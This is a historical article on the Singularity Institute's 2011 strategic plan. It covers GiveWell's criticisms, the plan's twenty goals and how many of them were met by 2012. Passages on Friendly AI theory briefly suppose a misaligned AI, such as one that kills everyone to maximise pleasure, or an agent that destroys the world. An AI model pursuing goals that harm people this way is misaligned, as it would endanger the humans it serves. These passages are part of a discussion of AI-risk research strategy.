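# The Singularity Institute's 2011 Strategic Plan

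## Why did the Singularity Institute write a strategic plan in 2011?

In August 2011 the Singularity Institute, a small charity in the San Francisco Bay Area, published its first strategic plan. The institute was eleven years old and worked on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It had a few paid staff, an annual conference and a busy web forum, but no agreed public account of how these served its mission. Several outsiders, some of them donors, had begun to ask for one that spring and summer.

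### The institute before 2011

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the organisation's later name, the institute's stated purpose in its early tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". So the founders meant to build the AI themselves. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) has a broader mission, "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", which does not specify who would create it.

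Both versions rest on the idea of an intelligence explosion. Machines overtake people in one domain after another, and at some point they will overtake people at designing AI. They can then improve their own design, which the institute expected to lead quickly to systems far more intelligent than any human. A great deal would then depend on those systems' goals. "Friendly AI" was the institute's term for a self-improving AI whose goals stay stable and humane throughout. The central technical problem is how to build a program that keeps rewriting its own source code while holding on to one overall goal. The institute wanted to solve this problem before anyone built a powerful AI.

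The institute's plans and leadership changed during its first decade. Yudkowsky published a "Plan to Singularity" in January 2000 and marked large parts of it obsolete that September. The institute launched a programming language called Flare in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. Tyler Emerson became executive director in 2004, and under him the institute moved to California, gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor and held the first Singularity Summit, its public conference, in 2006. Emerson left in early 2009. Michael Vassar took over as president, and around the same time Yudkowsky started LessWrong, an online forum on rationality that began with his own blog posts.

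In November 2009 Amy Willey, then an intern, discovered that money had been embezzled from the institute. The institute reported a theft loss of $118,803 for the year, equal to 22 per cent of its $541,080 budget. One entry in Timelines attributes the theft to a contractor, and another to two former employees. A commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* (2011) recalled that Vassar emailed donors that December but wrote that the pending legal action limited what he could tell them.

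Yudkowsky later explained, in the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, that the board disclosed the theft even though it expected donors to punish the disclosure. One reason he gave was that embezzlers who prey on charities typically go through many of them before one accepts the embarrassment and prosecutes. The disclosure is to the board's credit, but it does not answer a complaint that Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell made in 2012. In a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, he argued that a theft of that size in so small an organisation points to a major failure of hiring or of internal controls. Yudkowsky wrote in the same 2012 discussion that he had never claimed to be good at managing people and had kept trying to have others do it.

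In the spring of 2011 a LessWrong reader with no ties to the institute went through its tax filings from 2002 to 2009 and published the results as *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). (SIAI stands for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the charity's full name.) The finances were better than the reader had expected. Revenue had exceeded spending in every year except 2008, and the Summit had begun to earn a surplus in 2010. But the reserves would not have covered a year of operation, and a few people supplied most of the money; in 2007 Thiel and two others together gave $323,000. The reader decided to donate, but ended with questions that the filings could not answer, including whether the institute had a "game plan" for particular research problems, what it would do immediately with more money, and how donors could check the value of its research.

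### GiveWell's interview of February 2011

GiveWell had been asking the institute much the same questions directly. GiveWell (2010) wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. In February 2011 Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, followed up by interviewing Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, "and others". Karnofsky's published notes describe in detail the organisation as it was six months before the plan.

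Vassar, the president, was working on the Persistent Problems Group, a planned panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the research literature on popular but poorly understood topics, such as diet. The connection with AI was indirect, because success would show that skill at making sense of the world exists. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books on rationality. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications, while Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk prepared material for a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Murray's fellows worked on models of friendliness and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of other civilisations.

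All this cost about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, Vassar $60,000, Willey (by now chief operating officer) about $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. If it ran all year, the programme and these four salaries would make up roughly four fifths of all spending. The institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, and $250,000 of that, between a third and a half, came from Thiel.

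Karnofsky then asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more activity. He was told that the institute had no immediate plans for more funding. The Persistent Problems Group needed money, but it might not remain part of the institute. Money could also go toward better living and working quarters. Much later, with the groundwork done and the right team in place, a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year. The notes contain very little about uses for funding between the new quarters and that project.

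Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI could threaten human existence and that a friendly one, if it came first, would do astronomical good. But he doubted that this team, doing this work, would make any difference. He saw few achievements of the kind that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, commercial products or publications outside philosophy. The institute's representatives answered that it had often changed course. Flare, for example, might have become an impressive language, but Yudkowsky had decided that it solved the wrong problem. Some people had told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this argument, and the representatives said that they did too. That concession mattered because, if high stakes alone do not justify a donation, a charity must also show that it is competent and has a workable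 approach, and the institute had the least evidence on these points.

The notes probably give a fair picture of an organisation with no worked-out use for a larger budget. The institute did object to Murray's answers, calling them "problematic" and a poor representation of its positions in a reply on *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser*, a LessWrong thread from the end of 2011. The objection has some merit, since Murray ran a single programme. But Willey also went over the notes and supplied a figure for 2009 receipts ($631,794), and the answer about funding stayed the same. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the institute's main donors, had a similar impression. In the exchange that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) began in May, Tallinn remarked that the institute seemed to have enough money for its current work, and he wanted it to think about how to scale up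 the search for answers.

Readers of LessWrong noticed the gap too. Under *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one commenter was disappointed to find no definite plan for using additional money and feared that GiveWell would mark the institute down for it. Another, who had given £10 in total, complained that the institute kept its work secret, so donors had no idea what their money did. A defender pointed out that research depends on finding the right people and cannot simply expand as a health programme can. A fair reply was that the institute should then describe what its fellows had accomplished and say that there were people it would hire if it could afford them.

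### Who wrote the plan

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the drafting, came to the institute as an intern in April 2011. He very nearly did not apply. As Muehlhauser, in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, told the story, he was living in Los Angeles and assumed that he was not special enough even for an unpaid fellowship, until Louie Helm, a volunteer at the institute, called him on Skype and talked him into it. He arrived with criticisms of his own. His largest concern had been how little the institute published in academic journals, and in March he had written a LessWrong post on how it could do better. (Within weeks of arriving he changed his mind, mainly because journals are slow and consume a great deal of a writer's time.)

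The strategic plan was one of his first projects. By his own account, he spent over a hundred hours on it, working with everyone in the organisation. Helm helped, and the board ratified the plan. The institute released it on 26 August 2011. The LessWrong announcement, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), thanks him and Helm by name, and staff and volunteers in general.

Muehlhauser drafted the plan as an intern, though it opens with a letter signed by Vassar, the institute's president. The institute hired Muehlhauser as a researcher at the end of that summer and did not make him executive director until November.

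The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2011), said in its release notice that the plan was "part of an overall effort to increase transparency", and gave no other reason. The notice does not mention GiveWell, but the timing suggests a connection. Karnofsky posted the February interview to GiveWell's mailing list on 30 April and the exchange with Tallinn on 18 July, and the plan followed less than six weeks later. The plan also contains two lists that Murray had been unable to offer, one of what the institute would do at its existing level of funding and one of what it would do with $500,000 more. GiveWell's questions seem likely to have shaped the plan, though this evidence does not prove that they prompted it, and an intern interested in management might have proposed one anyway. In 2012, replying to Karnofsky's longer critique, *Thoughts on the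 Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser accepted that the complaints about the institute's past organisational competence were correct.

### The first reception

At least one donor immediately saw the plan as a response to the criticisms. This person had given $500 during a fundraising drive in January and had not been considering another gift, "especially after reading the disappointing interviews with GiveWell". Pleased by the steps towards transparency and efficiency, the donor gave another $500. One gift from a member of a sympathetic forum is weak evidence of how donors in general felt, although a second commenter agreed that many people had been wary of giving without a clearer idea of what the money would do.

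The other early comments on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* were friendly and rather specific. One reader asked why the institute planned to hand its rationality training (courses in reasoning and decision-making) to a separate organisation to concentrate on Friendly AI, yet keep the Summit. Muehlhauser replied that the institute might hand over the Summit too at some point, but that the training had priority. The reader still thought the document itself should explain the difference, since others would wonder too. The same reader objected to large cash prizes for solving research problems, arguing that mathematically minded people respond more to a good open problem than to money. The institute should therefore first state its problems precisely and publicise them, the reader said. Muehlhauser agreed and said that he and Yudkowsky were already working on this. Another commenter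 said that stating the problems precisely was by far the hardest part.

Another commenter wanted the institute to engage publicly with its best critics, including Karnofsky. The institute replied that it had an internal list of papers that would answer many of the objections, but did not want to be sidetracked into responding to every critic.

### From intern to executive director

Over the following months much of the leadership changed. Murray resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity. The institute hired Helm as director of development, and Shulman as a researcher alongside Muehlhauser. Vassar, who was launching a personalised medicine company, kept the title of president but gave up his salary, as he had proposed some months earlier. This left nobody to run the institute day to day. Muehlhauser was, in his own words, "the favorite choice for the job", and he got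 it within nine months of first contacting the institute.

Some supporters found Muehlhauser's quick rise odd. One asked whether it would look bad for the institute to have a director who had so recently been an intern. Muehlhauser was not worried, and replied that the institute put people where they could do the most good, regardless of how long they had been there. He did admit that the research team had lost a member to management.

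Muehlhauser soon used the plan to answer the question that had prompted much of the criticism, which was what the institute would do with new money. When a commenter on the *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser* thread advised potential donors to read the GiveWell interview first, Muehlhauser objected that the interview was old and that the institute had since answered this question, pointing first to the strategic plan.

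## What did the plan propose, and was it a good plan?

The plan was a sensible list of work for a small charity, but it gave donors few ways to check whether the charity was doing that work well. None of its 20 numbered goals had a deadline, and very few included a figure. The goals rested on a theory that the institute could make advanced AI safer by first building a community and a reputation, then using these to attract researchers and money. By the end of 2011 there was some evidence that the community brought in money, but much less that it brought in full-time researchers.

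### Three strategies and twenty goals

The Singularity Institute grouped its 20 goals under three strategies: solving research problems, gathering people and money, and improving the organisation. The table lists all the goals in shortened form.

| Strategy | Goals |
|---|---|
| 1. Research | 1.1 Clarify the open problems |
| | 1.2 Find and recruit researchers who can solve them |
| | 1.3 Solve open problems in Friendly AI theory |
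| | 1.4 Estimate current levels of AI risk |
| 2. People and money | 2.1 Continue the Singularity Summit |
| | 2.2 Cultivate LessWrong and the wider rationality community |
| | 2.3 Spread the message through public-facing academic work |
| | 2.4 Build ties with the optimal philanthropy, humanist and critical thinking communities |
| | 2.5 Expand the volunteer programme |
| | 2.6 Improve the institute's websites |
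| | 2.7 Apply for grants |
| | 2.8 Continue to address the public through the media and books |
| | 2.9 Improve relations with donors |
| 3. The organisation | 3.1 Encourage a new organisation to teach rationality |
| | 3.2 Follow Charity Navigator's guidelines on transparency and efficiency |
| | 3.3 Give new staff and fellows a proper orientation |
| | 3.4 Secure lines of credit |
| | 3.5 Earn a better safe return on reserves |
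| | 3.6 Ensure high standards of staff effectiveness |
| | 3.7 Advertise vacancies |

The research goals start with clarifying the problems because the institute did not yet have a full statement of them. Muehlhauser gave examples in a September 2011 interview published by the institute, now called MIRI. How can a program make good decisions when it can edit its own decision-making code? How can it keep the same goals when its picture of what the world consists of changes? How can programmers give it preferences about the outside world, rather than only about its own reward signal? He also wanted a way to extract a coherent set of values from human brains, which do not seem to contain one. A badly chosen goal could be disastrous. For example, an AI whose only goal was to maximise pleasure might kill everyone and turn the Earth's resources into computers running tiny, permanently blissful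 minds.

Muehlhauser admitted that understanding of Friendly AI was so primitive that the institute was unsure which fields, such as neuroscience, game theory or metaethics, would matter. Some vagueness in goal 1.3 was unavoidable, because the institute could not sensibly set a deadline for solving problems that nobody had yet stated. Goal 1.4, a strategic research goal, was more tractable. The institute wanted to estimate the prospects for artificial general intelligence and model the possible routes to an intelligence explosion.

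Staff would look for researchers by visiting universities, getting to know professors who taught relevant subjects, and attending programming and mathematics competitions. The institute would also use LessWrong to recruit supporters and to work on problems together, and would produce materials to make local meetups "more fun and more productive". It hoped to win corporate sponsors for the Summit and to hold profitable versions of it abroad, perhaps in Australia.

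The organisational goals were more basic. Two years after the theft, the institute committed to publishing audited accounts, a conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower policy, and to bringing its board up to five independent members. It wanted lines of credit because it kept running short of cash when it had to pay staff or rent a venue. Every employee would get a job description and keep a work log that the board could read.

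### Priorities and money

For 2011–2012 the institute chose four priorities: public-facing research; outreach, education and fundraising; organisational effectiveness; and the Summit. It expected the research to advance its mission directly, but also to make the institute more credible, which would help it raise funds and work with talented researchers. The research was therefore partly a way to gather support, which was mostly what the other three priorities were for.

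The plan then has two levels of expansion. At Level One, if fundraising held steady, the Summit would grow without extra money, and Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and return to Friendly AI research. The institute would redesign its website, enlarge the volunteer programme and invite four to eight more research associates.

Level Two was based on a lasting increase of $500,000 in fundraising, which would raise the institute's income by 70 to 100 per cent. The institute would hire two more full-time researchers and run a two-week summer programme for young people who had excelled in mathematics or computing contests. It would also offer large prizes for solving important problems, host professors on sabbatical, and hold workshops, perhaps with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford.

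This answered the question that had gone so badly in the interview, but only roughly, because none of the items has a price. Two researchers paid as much as Yudkowsky would have cost $160,000 a year before taxes and benefits. That would have left about $340,000 for the summer programme, prizes, visitors and workshops, and a donor could not tell how the institute would divide it.

### Community first, research later

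The reasons the institute gave for particular goals together suggest a theory of how it would gain support and find researchers, though it did not set this theory out in one place. In this theory, LessWrong and Yudkowsky's books would attract people who cared about careful reasoning. Some of them would give money or volunteer, and a few might be the technical researchers the institute needed. Published research would win over donors and academics who had no interest in an online forum.

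In a December 2011 video, Muehlhauser explained why the community should form around rationality in particular. He argued that nobody can try out an intelligence explosion and learn from the result, so researchers must predict correctly in advance, and ordinary human biases are a serious handicap. He also thought that people have to overcome several common false beliefs before they can understand the problem, and that a saner world would contain more supporters.

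Yudkowsky had been writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction intended to teach rationality. Muehlhauser's best evidence was his estimate that the story accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the money raised in the institute's summer 2011 fundraiser. The fundraiser brought in $250,000, so the story may have been worth $50,000 or more. Muehlhauser had not expected this, and the story does not appear in the plan.

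The evidence about talent was weaker. When Yudkowsky posted some open problems in decision theory on LessWrong, readers proposed solutions and improved on them, and a workshop and a mailing list followed. Muehlhauser compared this with the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Tim Gowers posted a hard problem on his blog and 27 people solved it in 37 days, though he conceded that the LessWrong work had gone more slowly. But the institute also needed people who would do this work full time. In November 2011 Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, objected that years of blogging had not produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher.

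Muehlhauser is nearly a counterexample. He had caught the institute's attention by quickly earning more than 10,000 points from readers on LessWrong, and his main research subject there was what a Friendly AI should value, but his promotion soon took him away from research. In December he estimated that the conceptual work for 30 to 40 papers was done and they only needed to be written. The community had evidently not supplied enough people even to write them.

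Karnofsky raised a broader form of the objection in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote that the institute aimed to develop Friendly AI or the theory behind it, but that its core staff seemed more focused on LessWrong posts and rationality training. He gathered from the strategic plan that Yudkowsky was concentrating on popular books. Karnofsky doubted that any of this helped develop the theory or reached the people most likely to build advanced AI. He acknowledged that the institute might be promoting rationality to win better support later, but argued that it would then need to test whether its staff had special insight into rationality, and he saw no sign that it was doing so.

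Muehlhauser considered this objection "pretty easy to answer". In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, which he posted that July, he wrote that a Friendly AI team needs at least a few million dollars a year and enough smart, altruistic people who care about AI risk that some of them are exceptional mathematicians. The institute had lacked both the money and the people until very recently, and he thought it could get them mostly by building a movement.

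That is a coherent reason for the order of work, but the plan covers only the first stage. Even at Level Two the institute would have had about $1 million to $1.2 million a year, well short of a few million. The plan has no further level, and it sets no community size or budget at which the institute would turn mainly to research. The closest thing to such a threshold was Yudkowsky's return to Friendly AI once he had finished his books. By December 2011 Muehlhauser instead expected him back full time after the new rationality organisation launched. Without a threshold, a charity can go on building its movement indefinitely. In a strategy conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), a MIRI representative told Karnofsky that community-building, rationality training and strategic research had kept it busy for most of its history.

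Karnofsky replied to Muehlhauser that a broad mission raises the standard a charity must meet. An organisation with one narrow research task can promise particular results, and donors can hold it to them. Donors to a movement have much less to judge it by, so they need great confidence in the people who run it. Karnofsky had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays, the Harry Potter story and the Summit, but did not think they justified that confidence. His demand was reasonable, and it made the plan's missing thresholds a more serious problem.

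### Why give up the training and keep the Summit?

The institute thought rationality was very important but wanted to stop teaching it because, according to Muehlhauser, many people did not see the connection between rationality and AI. Having two organisations would let each concentrate on its own subject and let supporters choose between them.

LessWrong readers of *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* offered further reasons. One speculated that rationality training could grow into a self-supporting programme in every major city, which would be excellent but might take up all of the institute's attention. Another thought that donors expected the institute to spend their money on AI. This commenter added that many atheists and sceptics, a natural audience for the training, regarded the singularity as a fringe belief, so a connection with it was more likely to harm the training's reputation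 than to help the institute's.

Some of this applies to the Summit too, since a large public conference also takes time away from research. The reader who had asked why the institute would keep the Summit pointed out that someone slightly uncharitable could conclude from the silence that people inside the institute opposed the training but not the Summit.

According to the plan, the Summit drew about 1,000 people and brought in funds, publicity and sometimes researchers. Several speakers had gone on to do relevant work, among them the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In February, Karnofsky (2011) had recorded the Summit as only slightly revenue-positive. Still, it was reasonable to keep a conference that covered its costs and occasionally found a collaborator. The institute planned to give up the courses but keep their audience on LessWrong, because it wanted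 a larger community of critical thinkers from which to recruit and raise funds.

### The dispute over Friendly AI theory

Karnofsky also doubted that the research at the centre of the plan was worth doing. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent if the institute switched on an AI that it had formally argued was Friendly, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and the institute itself said that a small error could be catastrophic.

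Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for instance, considers possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An "agent" would work out the best action and then carry it out. He saw no reason why a very advanced AI could not stop after displaying its results, as most software does. Researchers could then use such a tool to study the Friendly AI problem itself, and its help might make all the earlier theory obsolete. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

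Muehlhauser's reply drew on a separate response by Yudkowsky. They argued that tools have hidden dangers, and that both tools and agents require people who can look at a piece of mathematics and foresee its consequences for what humans value. Muehlhauser added that people have strong incentives to build agents because agents are more powerful. He added that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

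The point about incentives is hard to dismiss because it holds even if tools are perfectly safe. Karnofsky had partly anticipated it. He argued that a team reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would be unlikely to slow down to apply Friendliness theory, so security measures against such teams would do more good. Muehlhauser did not answer this argument directly. He answered the charge of irrelevance by saying that a Friendly AI team would not commit itself blindly to one theory, and that its members would become experts in, among other things, judging which research was likely to matter as AI developed. This approach makes the research less likely to become obsolete but success harder to recognise, since a donor can check a theorem more easily than a team's judgement.

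### Could anyone measure progress?

Karnofsky welcomed the plan and the institute's new monthly updates as gains in transparency. But he still felt that there were "no clear metrics or goals by which SI is committing to be measured", apart from basic tasks, such as designing a new website, and very vague ones, such as publishing more papers.

The text largely supports him. The only dates it gives for future work are the years 2011–2012, in the heading to the priorities. Yudkowsky is the only staff member it assigns a task by name, the books on rationality. Apart from the extra $500,000, its main figures are the five board members, the four to eight associates, the two researchers and the length of the summer programme. The institute had baselines, such as the Summit's attendance and LessWrong's 100,000 monthly visitors, but set no target for either. Yet under goal 3.6 it wanted to give all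 its staff "temporally defined goals".

His criticism is a little too sweeping, because many of the sub-goals on transparency, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, are easy to check. But these were administrative, and the goals closest to the mission were the hardest to assess. The difficulty of the mathematics only partly excuses this. The institute could have counted papers, recruits and new donors. It had dozens of papers waiting and could have promised to finish, say, ten of them by the end of 2012.

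Karnofsky saw the missing metrics as part of a wider resistance to feedback. He argued that charities lack the quick signals of failure that people in other fields get, so they have to create their own tests. He suggested that the institute could seek endorsements from more impressive people or develop useful inventions, preferably ones that would sell. Muehlhauser answered that commercial products would distract from the mission, and that research on events 30 years away offers no quick feedback. But he also volunteered that the Future of Humanity Institute had produced many peer-reviewed publications and won some major awards doing this kind of work, which weakens his defence considerably. On endorsements, he wrote that as far as he knew the institute had never tried very hard to get them, and that this was changing.

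Muehlhauser conceded the complaints about past competence. He also commented on a draft of the critique that the institute had never answered the mistaken complaints in clear writing. Karnofsky put this comment at the top of his post and counted it significantly in the institute's favour. In his July reply Muehlhauser went further, writing that the institute's leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development". He maintained that reforming the institute would be easier than starting afresh, since it already had donors, attention and skilled people. He did not answer the complaint about metrics in that reply, but six days later he published a review of the institute's progress on each goal in the plan.

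## Which of the plan's goals were met?

By July 2012 the institute had fully met ten of the plan's 20 goals, none of them research goals, and partly met five. It had completed little or nothing on the other five.

Most of the evidence comes from the 2012 review that Muehlhauser, the plan's main author, posted on LessWrong. He was assessing his own work, and he had a reason to be generous because he ended the review by asking for donations to a fundraising drive. But he also admitted to several failures and judged the institute "a bit behind" where he had hoped it would be. Although the plan had no deadlines, he recalled hoping to achieve most of the goals by the end of 2012, knowing that the list was longer than the institute could manage.

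The review also served as the 2012 update to the plan. The institute does not seem to have issued a revised edition that year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later marked the 2011 plan obsolete and referred readers to its 2013 priorities.

### The outcome of each goal

In the table, "met" means the institute had completed the work set out in the goal and its sub-goals by July 2012. "Partly" means it had completed only some of that work, and "not met" means it had completed little or none, even if work had begun. If a goal was only to increase or improve something, clear progress counts as meeting it.

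| Goal | Outcome | Position in July 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Clarify open problems | Partly | One overview article, with a fuller series to come |
| 1.2 Recruit researchers | Partly | New associates and remote researchers, but no recruiting at universities or contests |
| 1.3 Solve open problems | Not met | Some progress in decision theory |
| 1.4 Estimate AI risk | Not met | Scattered analysis and an unfinished computer model |
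| 2.1 Continue the Summit | Met | A 2011 Summit with corporate sponsors |
| 2.2 Cultivate LessWrong | Met | New supporters, joint problem-solving and a guide to running meetups |
| 2.3 Public-facing academic work | Met | Several papers out or on the way |
| 2.4 Ties with like-minded communities | Met | New contacts, mostly out of public view |
| 2.5 Expand volunteering | Met | By the institute's estimate, two to five times as much work a month |
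| 2.6 Improve websites | Partly | A new main site, but no videos or articles for outside sites |
| 2.7 Apply for grants | Not met | Postponed |
| 2.8 Media and books | Not met | Little media work, and the books on hold |
| 2.9 Donor relations | Met | A working donor database and regular updates |
| 3.1 Rationality organisation | Met | CFAR running courses |
| 3.2 Transparency | Partly | Six of nine steps complete |
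| 3.3 Staff orientation | Not met | Materials still in preparation |
| 3.4 Lines of credit | Met | Credit in place |
| 3.5 Return on reserves | Met | Much of the money in a high-interest account |
| 3.6 Staff effectiveness | Partly | Work logs, but no job descriptions |
| 3.7 Advertise vacancies | Met | Several months of public advertisements |

In MIRI's *Summer Challenge* (2012), the institute told donors that it had achieved "most of the near-term goals". That is only just true. The institute met ten of 18 goals, leaving out two unmet ones that Muehlhauser described as longer-term aims, solving open problems and applying for grants. The appeal to donors also presented the outline of open research problems as finished, whereas Muehlhauser wrote in the review that the institute had done this only "to some degree".

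His explanation for the grants is doubtful too. He wrote that applying for them was always a longer-range goal and that the institute needed fixing first. But seven months earlier, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011) had listed targeted grants among the institute's plans for donors' money.

Outreach and administration advanced further than research. The institute met six of its nine goals for people and money and four of its seven organisational goals, but none of its four research goals. Muehlhauser's wording of the goals explains only part of this gap. The institute could "continue" a conference or "improve" its donor relations with modest effort, while goal 1.3 required actual solutions. Goal 1.4 is a fairer test, because a small team could have produced estimates and models of AI risk within a year. Muehlhauser admitted that the institute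 had done little of this, and said he would have liked the money to hire a researcher for it.

### Papers and researchers

In the review, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had "more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all past years combined". This claim had begun as a forecast, when Helm described the papers as "forthcoming" in the March progress report. Many of them did not appear in time. In an update to the LessWrong post *Three new papers on AI risk*, Muehlhauser blamed academic publishing delays and gave a corrected list for the year.

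The corrected list includes a paper by Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom on what human evolution implies about the difficulty of building AI. It also includes four papers by research associates, three of them from one conference on artificial general intelligence. Muehlhauser's chapters with Salamon and with Helm were not published that year. They were for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection whose publication MIRI (2013) announced the following April. The institute's researchers and associates wrote four of the book's 20 chapters.

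Muehlhauser's claim may be true even of the corrected list, since by his own account the institute had published very few peer-reviewed papers before September 2011. But he gave no figure for the earlier years, and associates, not staff, wrote much of what appeared in 2012. In December, MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) reported 11 new research publications for the year but did not repeat the comparison.

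Output had still improved since the institute last set public goals, in the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge, which asked donors to fund a list of projects. An outside author never delivered one of the papers, and the status of two older submissions became uncertain when a journal cancelled its special issue. A LessWrong reader who had suggested using the 2010 challenge to test the institute compared it with the 2012 review and concluded that Muehlhauser was turning the institute around.

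The institute also recruited about half a dozen research associates, within the plan's range of four to eight, and nearly a dozen remote researchers, who helped with its backlog of unwritten papers. In May 2012 Muehlhauser had a dozen papers in development. He directed each one and intended to write the final draft, but his collaborators were to put in 80 to 95 per cent of the hours. A few of the remote researchers, including Kaj Sotala, worked full time. By December the institute listed Sotala and Alex Altair as its two new research hires for the year.

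Work on the mathematics of Friendly AI picked up only after the review. From 11 to 18 November 2012, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász met to work on one open problem. They estimated that their progress was worth one to three papers. MIRI later called the meeting its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, and described one of the results on its blog. Bárász was also one of eight donors who supplied matching funds for that winter's appeal, which is slight evidence for the institute's theory that one community could provide both money and researchers.

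### The launch of CFAR

Muehlhauser thought that creating CFAR, the new rationality organisation, was perhaps the most impressive thing the institute did that year. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Center for Applied Rationality*. By July it had charitable status, its own website and more than 18 hours of lessons on topics such as weighing evidence and making accurate predictions. It held trial retreats in May and June and had run five workshops by December, including one for entrepreneurs.

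Participants in the May retreat averaged 9.4 out of 10 when asked whether they were glad they had come, but people can enjoy a course without reasoning any better afterwards. CFAR had begun a more demanding test, a one-year randomised study comparing people from the June retreat with a control group on reasoning ability and several measures of success in life. Karnofsky had asked for roughly this kind of evidence.

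The launch took much of the institute's attention. Muehlhauser gave it as the main reason the institute was behind, since dozens of smaller pieces had to work together. He did not say how much staff time it took, but some of that time seems to have been Salamon's. She was helping to found CFAR while also building the computer model of AI risk that the institute needed for goal 1.4, and the model was unfinished in July.

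The outreach record also looks broader than it was because Muehlhauser cited CFAR's early work as evidence of progress on three separate goals: encouraging critical thinking, building ties with like-minded communities, and setting up the new organisation. He then marked all four of the plan's near-term priorities "Check", in a summary that the institute reprinted in *SI’s Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012). CFAR was the only achievement he named for outreach, education and fundraising.

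### Management by the book

Muehlhauser had no management experience when he became executive director. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that his method was to read what experts say about a problem, consult people who have solved it before, and do what they recommend. When he called the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

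Muehlhauser drew many of his reforms from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. Before September 2011, he wrote, the institute had no usable donor database, tracked the cost of almost none of its major projects and ignored its accountant's recommendations. By May 2012 it had a database and spreadsheets of project costs, and he was meeting each staff member regularly and reading their work logs. The institute had also merged its bank accounts, with three or four people checking them, and had won court judgments for much of the money it had lost to theft. He claimed only that the institute was finally reaching a "basic" level of organisation.

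Only some of these reforms came from the strategic plan. It included the donor database and the work logs, but not project cost tracking or closer monitoring of the bank accounts, which was the most direct protection against another theft. Some reforms were older than the plan. Amy Willey had started monthly board meetings in February 2010 and monthly financial reports that December, and had helped cancel programmes that achieved little for their cost.

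Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser disagreed in public about why the reforms had taken so long. Yudkowsky wrote that they had required more money than the institute had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that most of them cost very little, and that the obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality". Yudkowsky then clarified that he had meant only that the funding had kept the institute going until it found Muehlhauser, and had let it risk paying him before anyone knew he would become director.

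These positions are compatible. Money gave the institute time, but setting up a database or a work log required little more than knowing that charities keep them. Lack of knowledge may not fully explain the delay, though, because another commenter said Yudkowsky had read the same beginner's guide in 2000, while he was founding the institute. A commenter who had watched several other charities go through the same change thought the delay was quite normal, and said that small groups often take years to become professionally run and then feel stupid about how long it took.

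### Transparency and the missing audit

The institute took six of the nine steps towards transparency listed in goal 3.2. It posted its tax filings and a list of its board members on its website, and published policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowing, privacy and the pay of its senior officers.

The other three steps were a record-keeping policy, a board with five independent members, and audited accounts. The records policy was in progress. Muehlhauser abandoned the larger board because he had heard "too many nightmare stories" about getting things done with one. The institute needed a professional bookkeeper to clean up its processes before an accountant could audit the books, and it was still interviewing bookkeepers in July.

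Counting six of the nine steps as complete therefore overstates the progress. The institute could complete all six by publishing documents that it wrote or already had, whereas independent board members and an auditor would have provided an outside check on the staff. After the theft, the audit was probably the most important of the nine. The institute offered to let donors earmark gifts for the bookkeeper and the audit. One LessWrong reader was unimpressed, and pointed out that a partner's family owned a smaller company and kept its books in order. The institute's list of accomplishments that December did not include an audit.

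### Fundraising in 2012

The institute met its target in all three of its fundraising drives between the end of 2011 and the beginning of 2013, though it was often short of cash between drives. The first drive had raised only a fifth of its $100,000 target when the institute appealed to LessWrong readers in late 2011, but it finished well above the target, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012).

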